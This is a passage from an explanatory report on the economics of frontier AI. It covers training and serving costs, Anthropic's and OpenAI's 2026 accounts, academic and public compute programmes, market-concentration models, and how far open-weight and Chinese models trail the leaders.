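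If DeepSeek's ratio was similar to those of the three companies, it would have spent between $25 million and $58 million on research compute for DeepSeek-V3. This is only a guess, but even $58 million is about 1% of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024.

The cost of staying in the lead can rise even when the final training run uses less compute. GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Based on the electric capacity OpenAI has disclosed, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's data centers have the computing power of about 1.7 million H100 chips. If OpenAI could use all of it at once, the $690 million run in the worked example would take eight and a half days.

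If most of the money goes to finding out what works, a company that learns this from published papers, rumors or a rival's outputs can in principle skip much of the expense. Such a company would be expected to spend a larger share of its compute on final training runs. MiniMax fits this pattern, and Anthropic has accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train on. Z.ai doesn't clearly fit, since its share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to settle the question.

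### What it costs to answer requests

Once a model is on sale, the amount of computation for each token still depends mainly on its active parameters. Its total parameters determine how many chips it takes to run even one copy, because the chips must also hold experts that the current token doesn't use but the next one might.

The next table shows this calculation for three open-weight models and an imaginary dense one. It assumes H100 chips that have 80 gigabytes of memory and cost $2 an hour each, and one byte per parameter. It also assumes that each chip performs 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 10% of its peak, because generating text uses chips less efficiently than pre-training does.

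| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Fewest chips for one copy | Cost of one copy for a year | Cost per million tokens when fully used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | 1 | $17,500 | $0.30 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 billion | 16 billion | 7 | $123,000 | $0.18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 35 | $613,000 | $1.16 |
| Imaginary dense model | 2.8 trillion | 2.8 trillion | 35 | $613,000 | $31 |

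These figures are illustrative, not any operator's actual costs. Real systems use more chips than these figures assume, because operators also need memory for the text each user has sent. But the pattern doesn't depend on the exact numbers. DeepSeek's model has 20 times as many total parameters as Alibaba's, yet it costs less per token if enough people use it.

Large sparse models are hard for a small company to sell because it may not have enough customers to keep the chips busy. The 35 chips for Kimi K3.1 Pro cost $70 an hour whether or not anyone uses them. Fully used, they would produce about 60 million tokens an hour, at a cost of $1.16 per million. An operator with customers for only 1 million tokens an hour would pay $70 per million.

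For a dense model, the arithmetic becomes too expensive first. Claude Fable 5.2 sells for $40 per million output tokens. Under the same assumptions, a dense model with 10 trillion parameters would cost $111 per million tokens to run, so a company charging Fable's price would lose money on every answer. A sparse model with 10 trillion total parameters and 300 billion active ones would cost about $3.30 per million tokens, but one copy would need at least 125 chips. A company can sell a model that large if it has enough customers to keep the chips busy.

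The limit on model size rises as hardware and software improve. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing power of its chips grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore do about 1.8 times as much of this work. The cost of memory works against larger models, because models with large total parameter counts need a lot of it. Epoch AI finds that memory now makes up 63% of an AI chip's component costs, up from 52% in early 2024.

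An AI company can earn more from customers than it spends on serving them and still not cover its research. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic had $4.5 billion in revenue in 2025 and spent $2.7 billion on compute to answer requests. That left $1.8 billion, but its research compute cost $4.1 billion, and staff and everything else cost another $2.9 billion. Z.ai was much further from covering its costs, earning $27 million in the first half of 2025 and spending $183 million on research compute.

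### The 2026 accounts of Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's figures come from documents it filed before selling shares to the public, and OpenAI's from press reports of what it told investors. These are the results for the third quarter of 2026, in billions of dollars:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 17.0 | 10.0 |
| Revenue in the previous quarter | 11.6 | 6.7 |
| Adjusted operating result | About +2.5 | −10.9 |
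| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | −109% |

"Adjusted" means both companies leave out the cost of shares they give to employees. Anthropic also leaves out about $2 billion in charges for matching its employees' donations. With everything included, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

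Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on computing power it had rented at short notice, which costs significantly more than capacity under its multi-year contracts. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, estimates that Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on compute and infrastructure in the quarter, including about $5 billion on short-notice rentals. Compute therefore took 58% of revenue. Price cuts and discounts also cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue compared with the second quarter.

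Anthropic's net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of it was an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares, which became more valuable as the company did. That charge has little to do with the cost of building models.

The filing also lists about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for compute and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports $150 billion to $175 billion in expected compute payments outside that total. Long contracts should lower the price of each chip-hour, but they also commit Anthropic to paying for the chips if demand falls. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers, by contrast, can leave at any time.

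OpenAI is losing much more. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, relays reports that its adjusted loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, even though revenue grew by almost half. The Chinese financial site 金融界 reports in *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) that OpenAI also gave employees $2.6 billion in shares. Including those shares, the loss is about $13.5 billion.

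The two companies' revenues aren't quite comparable. Anthropic counts the full price of sales through its cloud partners, and OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them. This makes Anthropic look larger but can't explain the difference in profit, because Anthropic has to record the partners' share as a cost.

OpenAI was already losing large sums in 2025. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites a leaked financial statement for that year with $13.07 billion in revenue and $34 billion in costs. Close to half of those costs were payments to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute. Investors have kept funding OpenAI, which was raising money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

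Neither set of accounts gives the cost of a single model. Both combine the cost of making models with the cost of serving a very large number of customers, and a company with fewer customers could spend much less on serving them. The totals therefore overstate the cost of building one leading model, but they are a fair guide to what the leading companies spend to keep their position.

### What a newcomer would have to pay for

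How much a newcomer must spend depends on what it wants to do. A final run like DeepSeek-V3's costs a few million dollars in rented chips, which many companies and some universities can afford. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $690 million. If the newcomer also had to do research in the same proportion as OpenAI did in 2024, its research compute would cost about $7 billion. Matching Anthropic's present spending on compute would take close to $40 billion a year.

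Few AI companies earn nearly that much. According to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), every other dedicated model developer, including Mistral and the Chinese laboratories, had annual revenue below $1 billion when figures were last available, in late 2025 or 2026. If such a company spent a year's revenue on compute, it could buy about nine days of Anthropic's compute. Google and Meta, however, can pay for AI with money from their other businesses.

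Anthropic's history is more encouraging, because its customers have in effect paid for most of what it has spent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company had raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion of it. But Anthropic started when frontier training runs cost a few million dollars, and its revenue grew along with its costs. A company that starts now has to pay 2026 prices before it has any customers.

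Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion up front. A developer without that much cash could rely on borrowed money. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic got access to more than a gigawatt of Google's chips without paying for them first. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building program in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Lenders then committed $34.5 billion for the chips and about $15.2 billion for data centers. A separate company buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the debt.

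Epoch AI concludes that a shortage of finance is unlikely to limit the leading companies' compute in the near future. Anthropic's case is weaker evidence that newcomers can get financing. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover most of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stopped paying, and Google gave similar support for the data centers. Both profit when Anthropic uses more of Google's chips, and they have less reason to take that risk for a company with no customers.

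Such support makes borrowing cheaper. Lenders charged 5.75% on $24 billion of debt that Broadcom guaranteed, and 8.5% on $4.5 billion that it didn't. That gap is partly because the guaranteed lenders are also repaid first, so the guarantee alone is worth less than the full 2.75 percentage points. On $24 billion, the whole gap comes to $660 million a year, nearly the price of the training run in the worked example.

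## What universities and public laboratories can afford

A typical academic researcher can use about four AI chips at a time. The largest academic supercomputer in the United States would need about four years to complete one frontier training run, even if it did nothing else. University researchers still write most AI research papers, and on some tests public and non-profit laboratories have come within roughly a year of the frontier. People disagree about whether universities need to get closer.

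### The fall in large academic models

Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, studied 650 notable models and called a model large if its training compute was in the top quarter for its time. In the early 2010s, university teams built about 65% of the large models. By the early 2020s, their share was about 10%, and in 2022 companies working alone built about 81%. Companies' models grew much faster than academic ones. Academic models didn't necessarily shrink, since "large" is relative to other models of the time.

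The study left out models that were notable only because many people used them, which removes one bias toward companies.

The gap was widest among models that learn from huge amounts of unlabeled text or images. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, companies alone built 16 and universities alone built one. The largest model of this kind from an academic-led team was ProtT5-XXL, which processes protein sequences. Its developers could use supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, but they used less than 1% of the compute used for the largest company model.

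Lack of money is one cause. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), by the American computing professors Allen and Taufer, cites a survey of computing departments with PhD programs. A department at the 90th percentile spent $45.5 million on research in the latest year, so the $690 million training run priced earlier would take about 15 years of that spending. Besiroglu and colleagues write that large runs also need engineers who can split a model across thousands of chips and deal with hardware failures. Few universities employ such engineers, and PhD students usually work alone or in small teams.

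Academics responded by studying models that companies had released. Google released a language model called BERT in 2018. Papers about BERT and its variants at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, rose from 20 in 2019 to 65 in 2021, or about 3% of the conference's papers that year.

### Four chips for a few days

Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, asked 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions what hardware they could use. They could typically use four chips for days at a time. Some of the better-equipped ones could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. Of the respondents, 85% had no budget for renting cloud computers, and 41% said their university's cluster couldn't run one job across several machines. The sample is small, and it may not be representative because the team recruited people through Twitter, Slack and word of mouth.

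In a larger study, *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the median accepted paper also used four chips. The study covered 6,517 papers about large general-purpose models from 2022 to 2024 and surveyed 229 first authors. The true figure may be higher, because only about one paper in six stated a number. Among 140 papers with both a published figure and a survey answer, 46% of the first authors said they had used more chips than the paper reported.

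Over those three years, such papers grew from 2% to 35% of everything accepted at eight leading conferences, while most projects still used between one and eight chips. Researchers could join the field without more hardware because few trained models from scratch. Only 13% of the papers focused on pre-training, and those used significantly more chips than the rest. Meta's open-weight Llama models were the most popular.

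Khandelwal and colleagues also estimated how long four Nvidia A100 chips would take to train Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters that its developers had trained on 64 chips for three days. With standard settings, the four chips would need 41 days. After trying many combinations of ways to save memory and speed up the arithmetic, the researchers cut this to 18 days. They extrapolated these figures from a few timed training steps, assuming that the full runs would go smoothly.

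Training time rises quickly with model size. The 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia would take 170 days on the same four chips, far longer than most of the surveyed researchers could keep them. A frontier training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would take about 32,000 years on four A100s at 40% utilization.

Buying chips makes this kind of work cheaper than renting them. A machine with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 in 2024, while reserving a similar one from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000. The purchase price doesn't include the staff and electricity that a university has to provide for its own machine.

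### Academics still write most of the papers

If the shortage of chips were pushing academics out of AI research, their share of new papers should be falling. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, checked this using about 127,000 AI papers posted on the preprint server arXiv between 2021 and 2025. A language model sorted the papers by their authors' employers. It couldn't classify about a third, so the researchers inspected 50 of those from each year by hand and divided the rest in the same proportions. The table gives their adjusted counts and shares calculated from those counts.

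| Authors | Papers, 2021 | Papers, 2025 | Share, 2021 | Share, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities only | 8,056 | 28,541 | 64% | 64% |
| Companies only | 1,131 | 3,911 | 9% | 9% |
| Both | 3,332 | 12,380 | 27% | 28% |

The shares of published work hardly moved, even though the number of papers more than tripled and frontier training became far more expensive. Academics have kept their place in publishing research despite losing it in training the largest models. Companies may be keeping more of their results secret than before, in which case universities' share of published work would overstate their share of all research.

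Maganur and Kejriwal are more worried about how rarely academic and company researchers work together. Their index divides the share of papers with both kinds of author by the share expected if authors teamed up at random. For example, if 80% of authors were academics, 20% worked for companies, and every paper had five authors, random teaming would make about 67% of papers mixed (1 − 0.8⁵ − 0.2⁵). If only 20% were mixed, the index would be 0.20 / 0.67, or about 0.30. The actual index was usually between 0.23 and 0.37, or between 0.33 and 0.47 after the adjustment for unclassified papers.

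The researchers suggest that unequal access to compute is a likely cause. Their data barely support this, because the index was already low in early 2021 and showed no lasting trend afterwards. People in any field mostly write papers with colleagues from their own institution, which would keep the index well below 1 even if everyone had the same computers.

### What public money buys

The main American program for widening access is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR). The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds research, leads it. NAIRR brings together computers, data and AI models from government agencies, universities and companies, and researchers apply to use them. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* reports more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students since 2024. Half a year later, the pilot had supported about 900 research teams and educators,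 according to Allen and Taufer.

Individual contributions are small by industry standards. Jetstream2, a cloud system at Indiana University, offers 360 A100 chips, according to *Requesting Resources via the NAIRR Pilot* (2025). NSF also announced a gift of one million hours on Nvidia H100 chips from Voltage Park, a cloud company. At $2 an hour, the gift is worth $2 million. It would cover more than a third of DeepSeek-V3's final training run, but only 0.3% of the 347 million chip-hours in the frontier example. Split equally among 900 teams, it would give each four chips for about 12 days.

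NAIRR is becoming permanent. In September 2026, NSF awarded $35 million over five years for an operations center. According to UC San Diego's *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, the center will run a national portal, train users and coordinate the organizations that supply computers. The award of $7 million a year is for making existing machines easier to use and adds little computing power by itself. In August, NSF announced a separate $100 million program for state and regional AI computing hubs.

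Shared machines don't automatically reach the researchers with the fewest resources. Allen and Taufer report that, from 2014 to 2023, people at the most research-intensive universities made up about 71% of the users of America's national computing resources and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. Writing a successful application takes staff and experience, which well-funded universities already have.

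Britain and Canada have similar programs. Britain spent £250 million on the first stage of its AI Research Resource, which included the supercomputers Dawn in Cambridge and Isambard-AI in Bristol. The government plans to make the program 20 times as large by 2030, according to *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026). The Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025) had 19,475 "reference GPU units" to allocate on a platform that serves more than 20,000 researchers. A modern chip counts as several units, so there is much less than one chip per researcher.

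*An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (2026) identified 87 academic computing clusters. Fourteen were among the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, but only five of those relied mainly on the kind of chip that AI training needs. Australian institutions have an average of 355 such chips per 1,000 active users, according to *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025).

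### One supercomputer against one frontier run

Horizon, at the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC), is the largest academic supercomputer in the United States. Its 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips were operational by July 2026. An NSF adviser quoted in TACC's *Opening The Future of Science* (2026) puts the investment at over $400 million, which is less than the cost of renting the chips for the frontier run in the worked example.

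Running all year, Horizon's chips provide about 35 million chip-hours. Each Blackwell chip does roughly as much as 2.5 H100s, so that equals about 88 million H100-hours. The frontier run needs 347 million H100-hours, which would take the whole machine about four years. By then, the model would be far behind the frontier.

TACC couldn't give all of Horizon to one model anyway. TACC's machines serve about 3,000 projects and 40,000 users a year, according to *The Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC), the NSF Leadership Class Computing Facility* (Schopf, 2026). Many of the projects simulate things like earthquakes, galaxies and viruses. If 3,000 projects shared Horizon's AI chips equally, each would get slightly more than one chip.

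Europe has a larger public machine, JUPITER, at the Jülich research center in Germany. It has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, each with roughly the performance of an H100, and could finish the frontier run in about 20 months if no one else used it. Scientists, companies and public agencies can compete for extremely large allocations through EuroHPC JU, the body that coordinates Europe's public supercomputers.

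### What public and non-profit laboratories have built

Two models from 2025 show what is possible without a large company. Apertus came from two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Olmo 3 came from Ai2, a non-profit institute in Seattle. Both teams published their training data and methods as well as the models.

The next table compares their largest versions with DeepSeek-V3 and the frontier example. The compute figures come from the usual rule. The last column assumes that each run uses all of Horizon, at the speeds given above. Its figures for Olmo 3 and DeepSeek-V3 are based on the chip-hours their developers reported.

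| Model | Release | Active parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Time on Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | November 2025 | 32 billion | About 5.9 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 6 days |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 12 days |
| Apertus 70B | September 2025 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 18 days |
| Frontier example | – | 2 trillion | 42 trillion | 5 × 10²⁶ | 4 years |

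Apertus was a much weaker model than DeepSeek-V3, which was released more than eight months earlier and trained with about half as much compute, so a shortage of chips can't explain the gap. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B is an unusually close match for Apertus, with the same number of parameters and about the same amount of training text. In the Swiss team's tests, the two were about level on simple language tasks, but Apertus did worse on MMLU's exam questions. Llama 3.1 was 14 months old when Apertus was released, and the leading models by then could reason at length, which Apertus wasn't trained to do.

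Part of the gap came from the Swiss team's choices about data, which do little to raise a model's score on an English exam. The team used only publicly available text, left out websites that asked not to be included, and took about 40% of its data from languages other than English.

Olmo 3 came closer to the frontier with less compute. Ai2 reports that the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 H100s, from the start of training to the last tests. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is about $2.75 million, not counting earlier experiments or salaries. The model scored 76.8% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for DeepSeek-R1 ten months earlier. It scored 58.1% on GPQA's science questions, while R1 scored 71.5% on the Diamond set. The two teams ran their tests separately, so small differences mean little, but Olmo 3 was clearly further behind in science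 than in mathematics.

Olmo 3 was therefore at least ten months behind on its better subject, and its progress depended partly on companies, because Ai2 distilled other developers' models to train it.

### Whether universities need frontier-scale models

Some people argue that universities need models as large as industry's, because otherwise nobody independent can check what companies build or offer the public an alternative. Besiroglu and colleagues provide some evidence for this view, citing a Google employee who reportedly lost their job after co-writing a 2021 paper critical of large language models. Academics, especially those with tenure, can publish criticism at less risk.

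Academic teams also share their code more often. Among 94 NeurIPS papers that introduced new models, 81% of those from all-academic teams came with code. The rate for all-company teams, estimated by regression, is about 49%, though with so few papers the true gap could be much smaller. If companies do most of the large-scale work, outsiders will probably be able to check less of it.

These are good reasons for independent scrutiny, but they don't show that a university has to train a frontier model. An auditor who wants to know whether Claude or GPT is safe has to test that model. A university's own model of the same size would have different training data and safeguards, so testing it would reveal little about either. Besiroglu and colleagues recommend giving outside researchers controlled access to companies' models and paying independent auditors, both of which cost far less than a frontier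 training run.

The argument for a public alternative is stronger, and it doesn't depend on leading the field. Besiroglu and colleagues suggest that public computing should support models for areas companies neglect, such as tropical diseases and languages with little online text. Apertus is one such model. A hospital or government office that wants to inspect a model's training data may accept one that is a year behind the best. A year's delay would probably be too long for difficult scientific or programming work.

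Others think universities can contribute enough through new methods, evaluation and research on open-weight models. The steady share of academic papers supports this view, as does evidence that academic papers tend to be more novel. Khandelwal and colleagues use CLIP, an OpenAI model that connects images with text, to illustrate what small experiments can contribute. Researchers first attributed CLIP's strong results in 2021 to its training objective, and it took about three years for controlled experiments to show that they had given the objective too much credit. The correction might have come sooner if more academic groups had been able to run such experiments.

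It is less clear whether more compute makes academic research better. Hao and colleagues found that papers from institutions with more computing power tended to get more citations, but they acknowledge that reputation and connections probably contribute. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title from a study of language-processing papers. It measured compute by the theoretical speed of the largest set of chips each paper reported, not by how long researchers used them, so a brief test and a month of training on the same chips could count equally.

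Researchers who rely on open-weight models depend on companies to choose which models to release, and companies can stop releasing them. Most of these companies also keep their training data private, so researchers can't trace a particular fact or habit in a model to the text it came from. Olmo 3 and Apertus have open training data, but models like these still need someone to pay for their training.

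Gundlach and colleagues pointed out that small experiments can also miss methods that work better at large scale. A group with four A100s can perform about 1.6 × 10²² operations in a year of uninterrupted use, less than a seventieth of what Olmo 3 took.

Universities therefore have a good case for many more training runs of about Olmo 3's size, along with access to the companies' models. The case for one public run at the frontier is much weaker, because that run would cost about as much as 250 runs like Olmo 3's, and the country that paid for it would have to pay again within a year or so to keep up.

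## Whether the lead stays with a few companies: economic models and market data

A company that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep paying for new models, just as a government would. Whether a few companies keep the lead depends on who can keep paying and how much advantage the money buys. Some economists argue that the costs push AI towards a handful of suppliers, while a group at MIT argues that extra spending will buy less and less. Market data from 2025 and 2026 fit parts of both arguments. The same few companies usually reach each level of ability first, but other developers reach it within months.

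### High fixed costs and cheap answers

In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) divide a developer's costs into three parts. Training the model is a large fixed cost, adapting it to a particular use is a smaller one, and answering each request costs little. If a model costs $1 billion to develop and $1 per million tokens to run, a company that sells 100 trillion tokens has an average cost of $11 per million. A company that sells ten times as many has an average cost of $2, so it can charge a price at which the smaller company would lose money. The same model can also check code, plan holidays and edit text, so a developer can spread the fixed cost over many industries.

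Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one supplier can serve it more cheaply than several could. How close AI comes to this depends on both the fixed cost and the size of the market. If customers pay $60 billion a year more than it costs to answer their requests, and staying at the frontier costs each company $15 billion a year, the market can support four leading companies. If the cost of staying at the frontier then triples while the $60 billion only doubles, the market can support two.

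In 2024 Korinek and Vipra couldn't tell whether costs or revenue would grow faster. Both have since grown rapidly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times its 2025 figure. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and revenue like this pays for the next model.

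The market that Korinek and Vipra described didn't look much like a monopoly. Sixteen laboratories had overtaken the original GPT-4, and the leading models were close substitutes. The ranking they used pits models against each other on users' requests, and converts a difference of d points into a probability of winning:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The first and fourth models were 54 points apart, so the first would beat the fourth only about 58% of the time. When products are this similar, sellers tend to undercut each other until the price barely covers the cost of one more answer, which leaves nothing to pay for training. Korinek and Vipra compare this with the early internet platforms, which lost money for years until only one or two survived. They think rising costs already played an important role in the 2024 deals through which Microsoft, Amazon and Google effectively took over three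 AI start-ups.

Prices at the top now look healthier for the sellers, and Anthropic's more than covered the cost of answering requests in 2025.

Platforms also tend towards monopoly because each new user makes the service better for the others. That effect is weak here, since a ChatGPT user gains little directly when someone else joins. Data from users could have a similar effect by improving the model. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which the market tips towards a natural monopoly if such data improves a product strongly enough relative to how quickly the data loses value. The paper argues that the industry crosses that threshold as developers rely more on human feedback and AI-generated training text. But Korinek and Vipra don't consider user data the main source of better models, and they cite work by Gans showing that it can favor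 the company that is behind if the benefit of extra data falls quickly enough.

OpenAI's record since 2023 is evidence against the theory that early leaders lock in their position. At the end of that year, products running on its models took 69% of spending on generative AI, and Anthropic's share was too small to be listed separately. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was reporting far more revenue than OpenAI. The two companies' accounting differs, but OpenAI has clearly lost its dominance. The market is still concentrated, but Anthropic now leads it.

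### The $1,000 model

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that the advantage of a large budget will shrink even if the budget keeps growing. It compares two developers that both start with $1,000, enough for about 10²⁰ FLOP. One spends $1,000 on every new model, while the other increases its spending about 3.6-fold each year.

Both benefit from better chips, which do 1.4 times as much work per dollar each year, and from better methods, which make each operation 2.8 times as useful. The small developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year and the large one's 14-fold. A scaling law then turns effective compute, C, into loss:

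L = 1070 × C^−0.155 + 1.7

The 1.7 is the unavoidable loss. Under this formula, ten times the compute removes about 30% of the loss above that level, so the reduction is large at first but becomes very small as models improve. The next table applies the formula with the paper's constants.

| Years since the start | Large developer's budget | Small model's loss above the floor | Large model's loss above the floor | Gap |
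|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3 | $46,000 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 12 | $4.3 billion | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

The large developer's lead grows at first. Later it can barely reduce its loss any further, while the small developer still gains a lot from better chips and methods. Murray writes in *The rise of smaller ‘meek models’ could democratize AI systems*, an article from MIT's business school, that the lead peaks roughly five years after the start. The formula and constants in the paper put the peak at about 3.3 years. With the exponent from Kaplan's older scaling law, the paper's figure is about ten years.

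Year zero is when the small budget was enough for a state-of-the-art model, which for $1,000 was 2017. For a company that can pay for a $690 million training run in 2026 but can't increase its spending after that, year zero is 2026. By the same formula, it would fall further behind until about 2030, when the gap would peak at around 0.019, a tenth of the largest gap in the table.

The prospects are better for people who only want to use a model. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson also consider a user who can spend one cent per million tokens. They assume the effective size of the model this user can afford grows ninefold a year because of better chips, distillation and other savings. Under that assumption, the user's gap to the frontier closes much sooner than it does for someone training a model from scratch.

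Lynch draws the business lesson in Murray's article: "You can think of scale as a short-term strategy."

### Whether a small gap in loss is a small gap in usefulness

The argument assumes that two models with nearly the same loss, here a gap of 0.019, are nearly equally useful. But Gopher and Chinchilla were only slightly further apart in predicted loss, and their exam scores differed clearly.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson test the assumption by fitting an S-shaped curve relating loss to MMLU scores, and find the same rise and fall in the gap. They also consider tasks that require two to five correct answers in a row, and find that the large developer's advantage lasts longer on these. Many jobs for AI agents take far more steps. Two models that get each step right 99% and 99.9% of the time would score almost the same on a test of single steps, but the first would finish a 100-step task 37%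 of the time and the second 90%, if mistakes are independent and the models can't correct them.

They also calculate how much text an ideal observer, who knows the probabilities both models assign, would need to tell which one predicts better. With a 5% chance of error, the number of tokens needed is about 2.65 divided by the gap in loss. A gap of 0.20 takes 13 tokens and a gap of 0.019 takes about 140, roughly a paragraph. Real readers would need much more text, but a model close to the frontier can still be distinguishable from it.

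The paper notes that its conclusion may not hold where models compete directly, because a small advantage can be enough to win nearly every time, as it is for a runner who is 1% faster. The conclusion may also fail for models trained by reinforcement learning or on their own output, which account for most recent progress at the frontier. The formula describes how well a model imitates a fixed body of human text, but there is no obvious limit to how good a model can get at proving theorems or finding security flaws.

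The simulation also assumes that both developers get every improvement in methods immediately and in full, which is at least as doubtful. Leading companies no longer publish much of what they learn, and Gundlach's later experiments with other colleagues suggest that the most important improvements help large training runs more than small ones. If the small developer's methods improve 1.67-fold a year instead of 2.8-fold (half the rate on a logarithmic scale), the gap peaks at 0.34 instead of 0.20 and is still 0.21 after ten years.

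The paper's evidence from real models is mixed. By 2025, the gap on MMLU-Pro between the best model overall and the best one costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had shrunk markedly. When the researchers used parameter count as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed constant or growing, but they call that result inconclusive. The evidence is therefore stronger for the claim about using models than for the claim about building them.

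In his slides, also titled *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Thompson expects a natural monopoly if only large models have advanced abilities. If small models have them too, he expects the technology to spread widely, reaching both poorer countries and criminals.

### Laboratories with a tenth of the compute

The simulation compares budgets that end up millions of times apart, but real competitors are closer together. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. In April 2026 Epoch AI examined whether laboratories with so much less compute could catch up by using it more efficiently. An improvement helps them catch up only if it helps them more than it helps the leaders, because a tenfold gap remains if both sides become twice as efficient.

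Laboratories with fewer chips could try to invent better methods faster than the leaders do. A shortage of chips pushes a laboratory to take risks on ideas that save compute, and DeepSeek has produced several good ones. But testing ideas also takes compute, and the leaders can pay more for talent. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI thinks the richer laboratories are more likely to innovate faster, and points out that OpenAI and Google developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models.

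Copying a method costs less than inventing it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. But a laboratory that learned a rival's method on the day of release might still need three months to train a new model. The leaders can also copy from others, especially from open-weight models.

Training on the leaders' outputs is the most promising of these approaches, because it helps followers much more than leaders. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that it narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing it. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that American federal agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models in September 2026, while analysts said this wasn't the only explanation for their progress. The leaders can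 cut off followers' access to these outputs by keeping their best models to themselves or selling them only to selected customers.

Epoch AI concludes that these laboratories probably can't compete at the frontier while the compute gap stays tenfold, though a breakthrough as large as reasoning models could change that. The gap may also change. American export controls restrict Chinese companies' access to chips, but smuggling, renting and domestic production weaken the controls' effect. Epoch AI finds trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips reaching China illegally through Malaysia.

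### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI has measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones on its capabilities index, and has similarly compared Chinese and American models. Two government bodies, the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), have run their own tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares results on 17 public and private benchmarks.

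| Models that trail | Measure | Lag behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight, January to May 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months |
| Open-weight | Public benchmarks (LessWrong analysis) | 4 to 6 months |
| Open-weight | Private benchmarks (LessWrong analysis) | 8 to 10 months |
| Chinese, since 2023 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI's tests in five fields | About 8 months |
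| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | AISI's cybersecurity tests | 4 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Epoch AI's cybersecurity index | 6 to 7 months |

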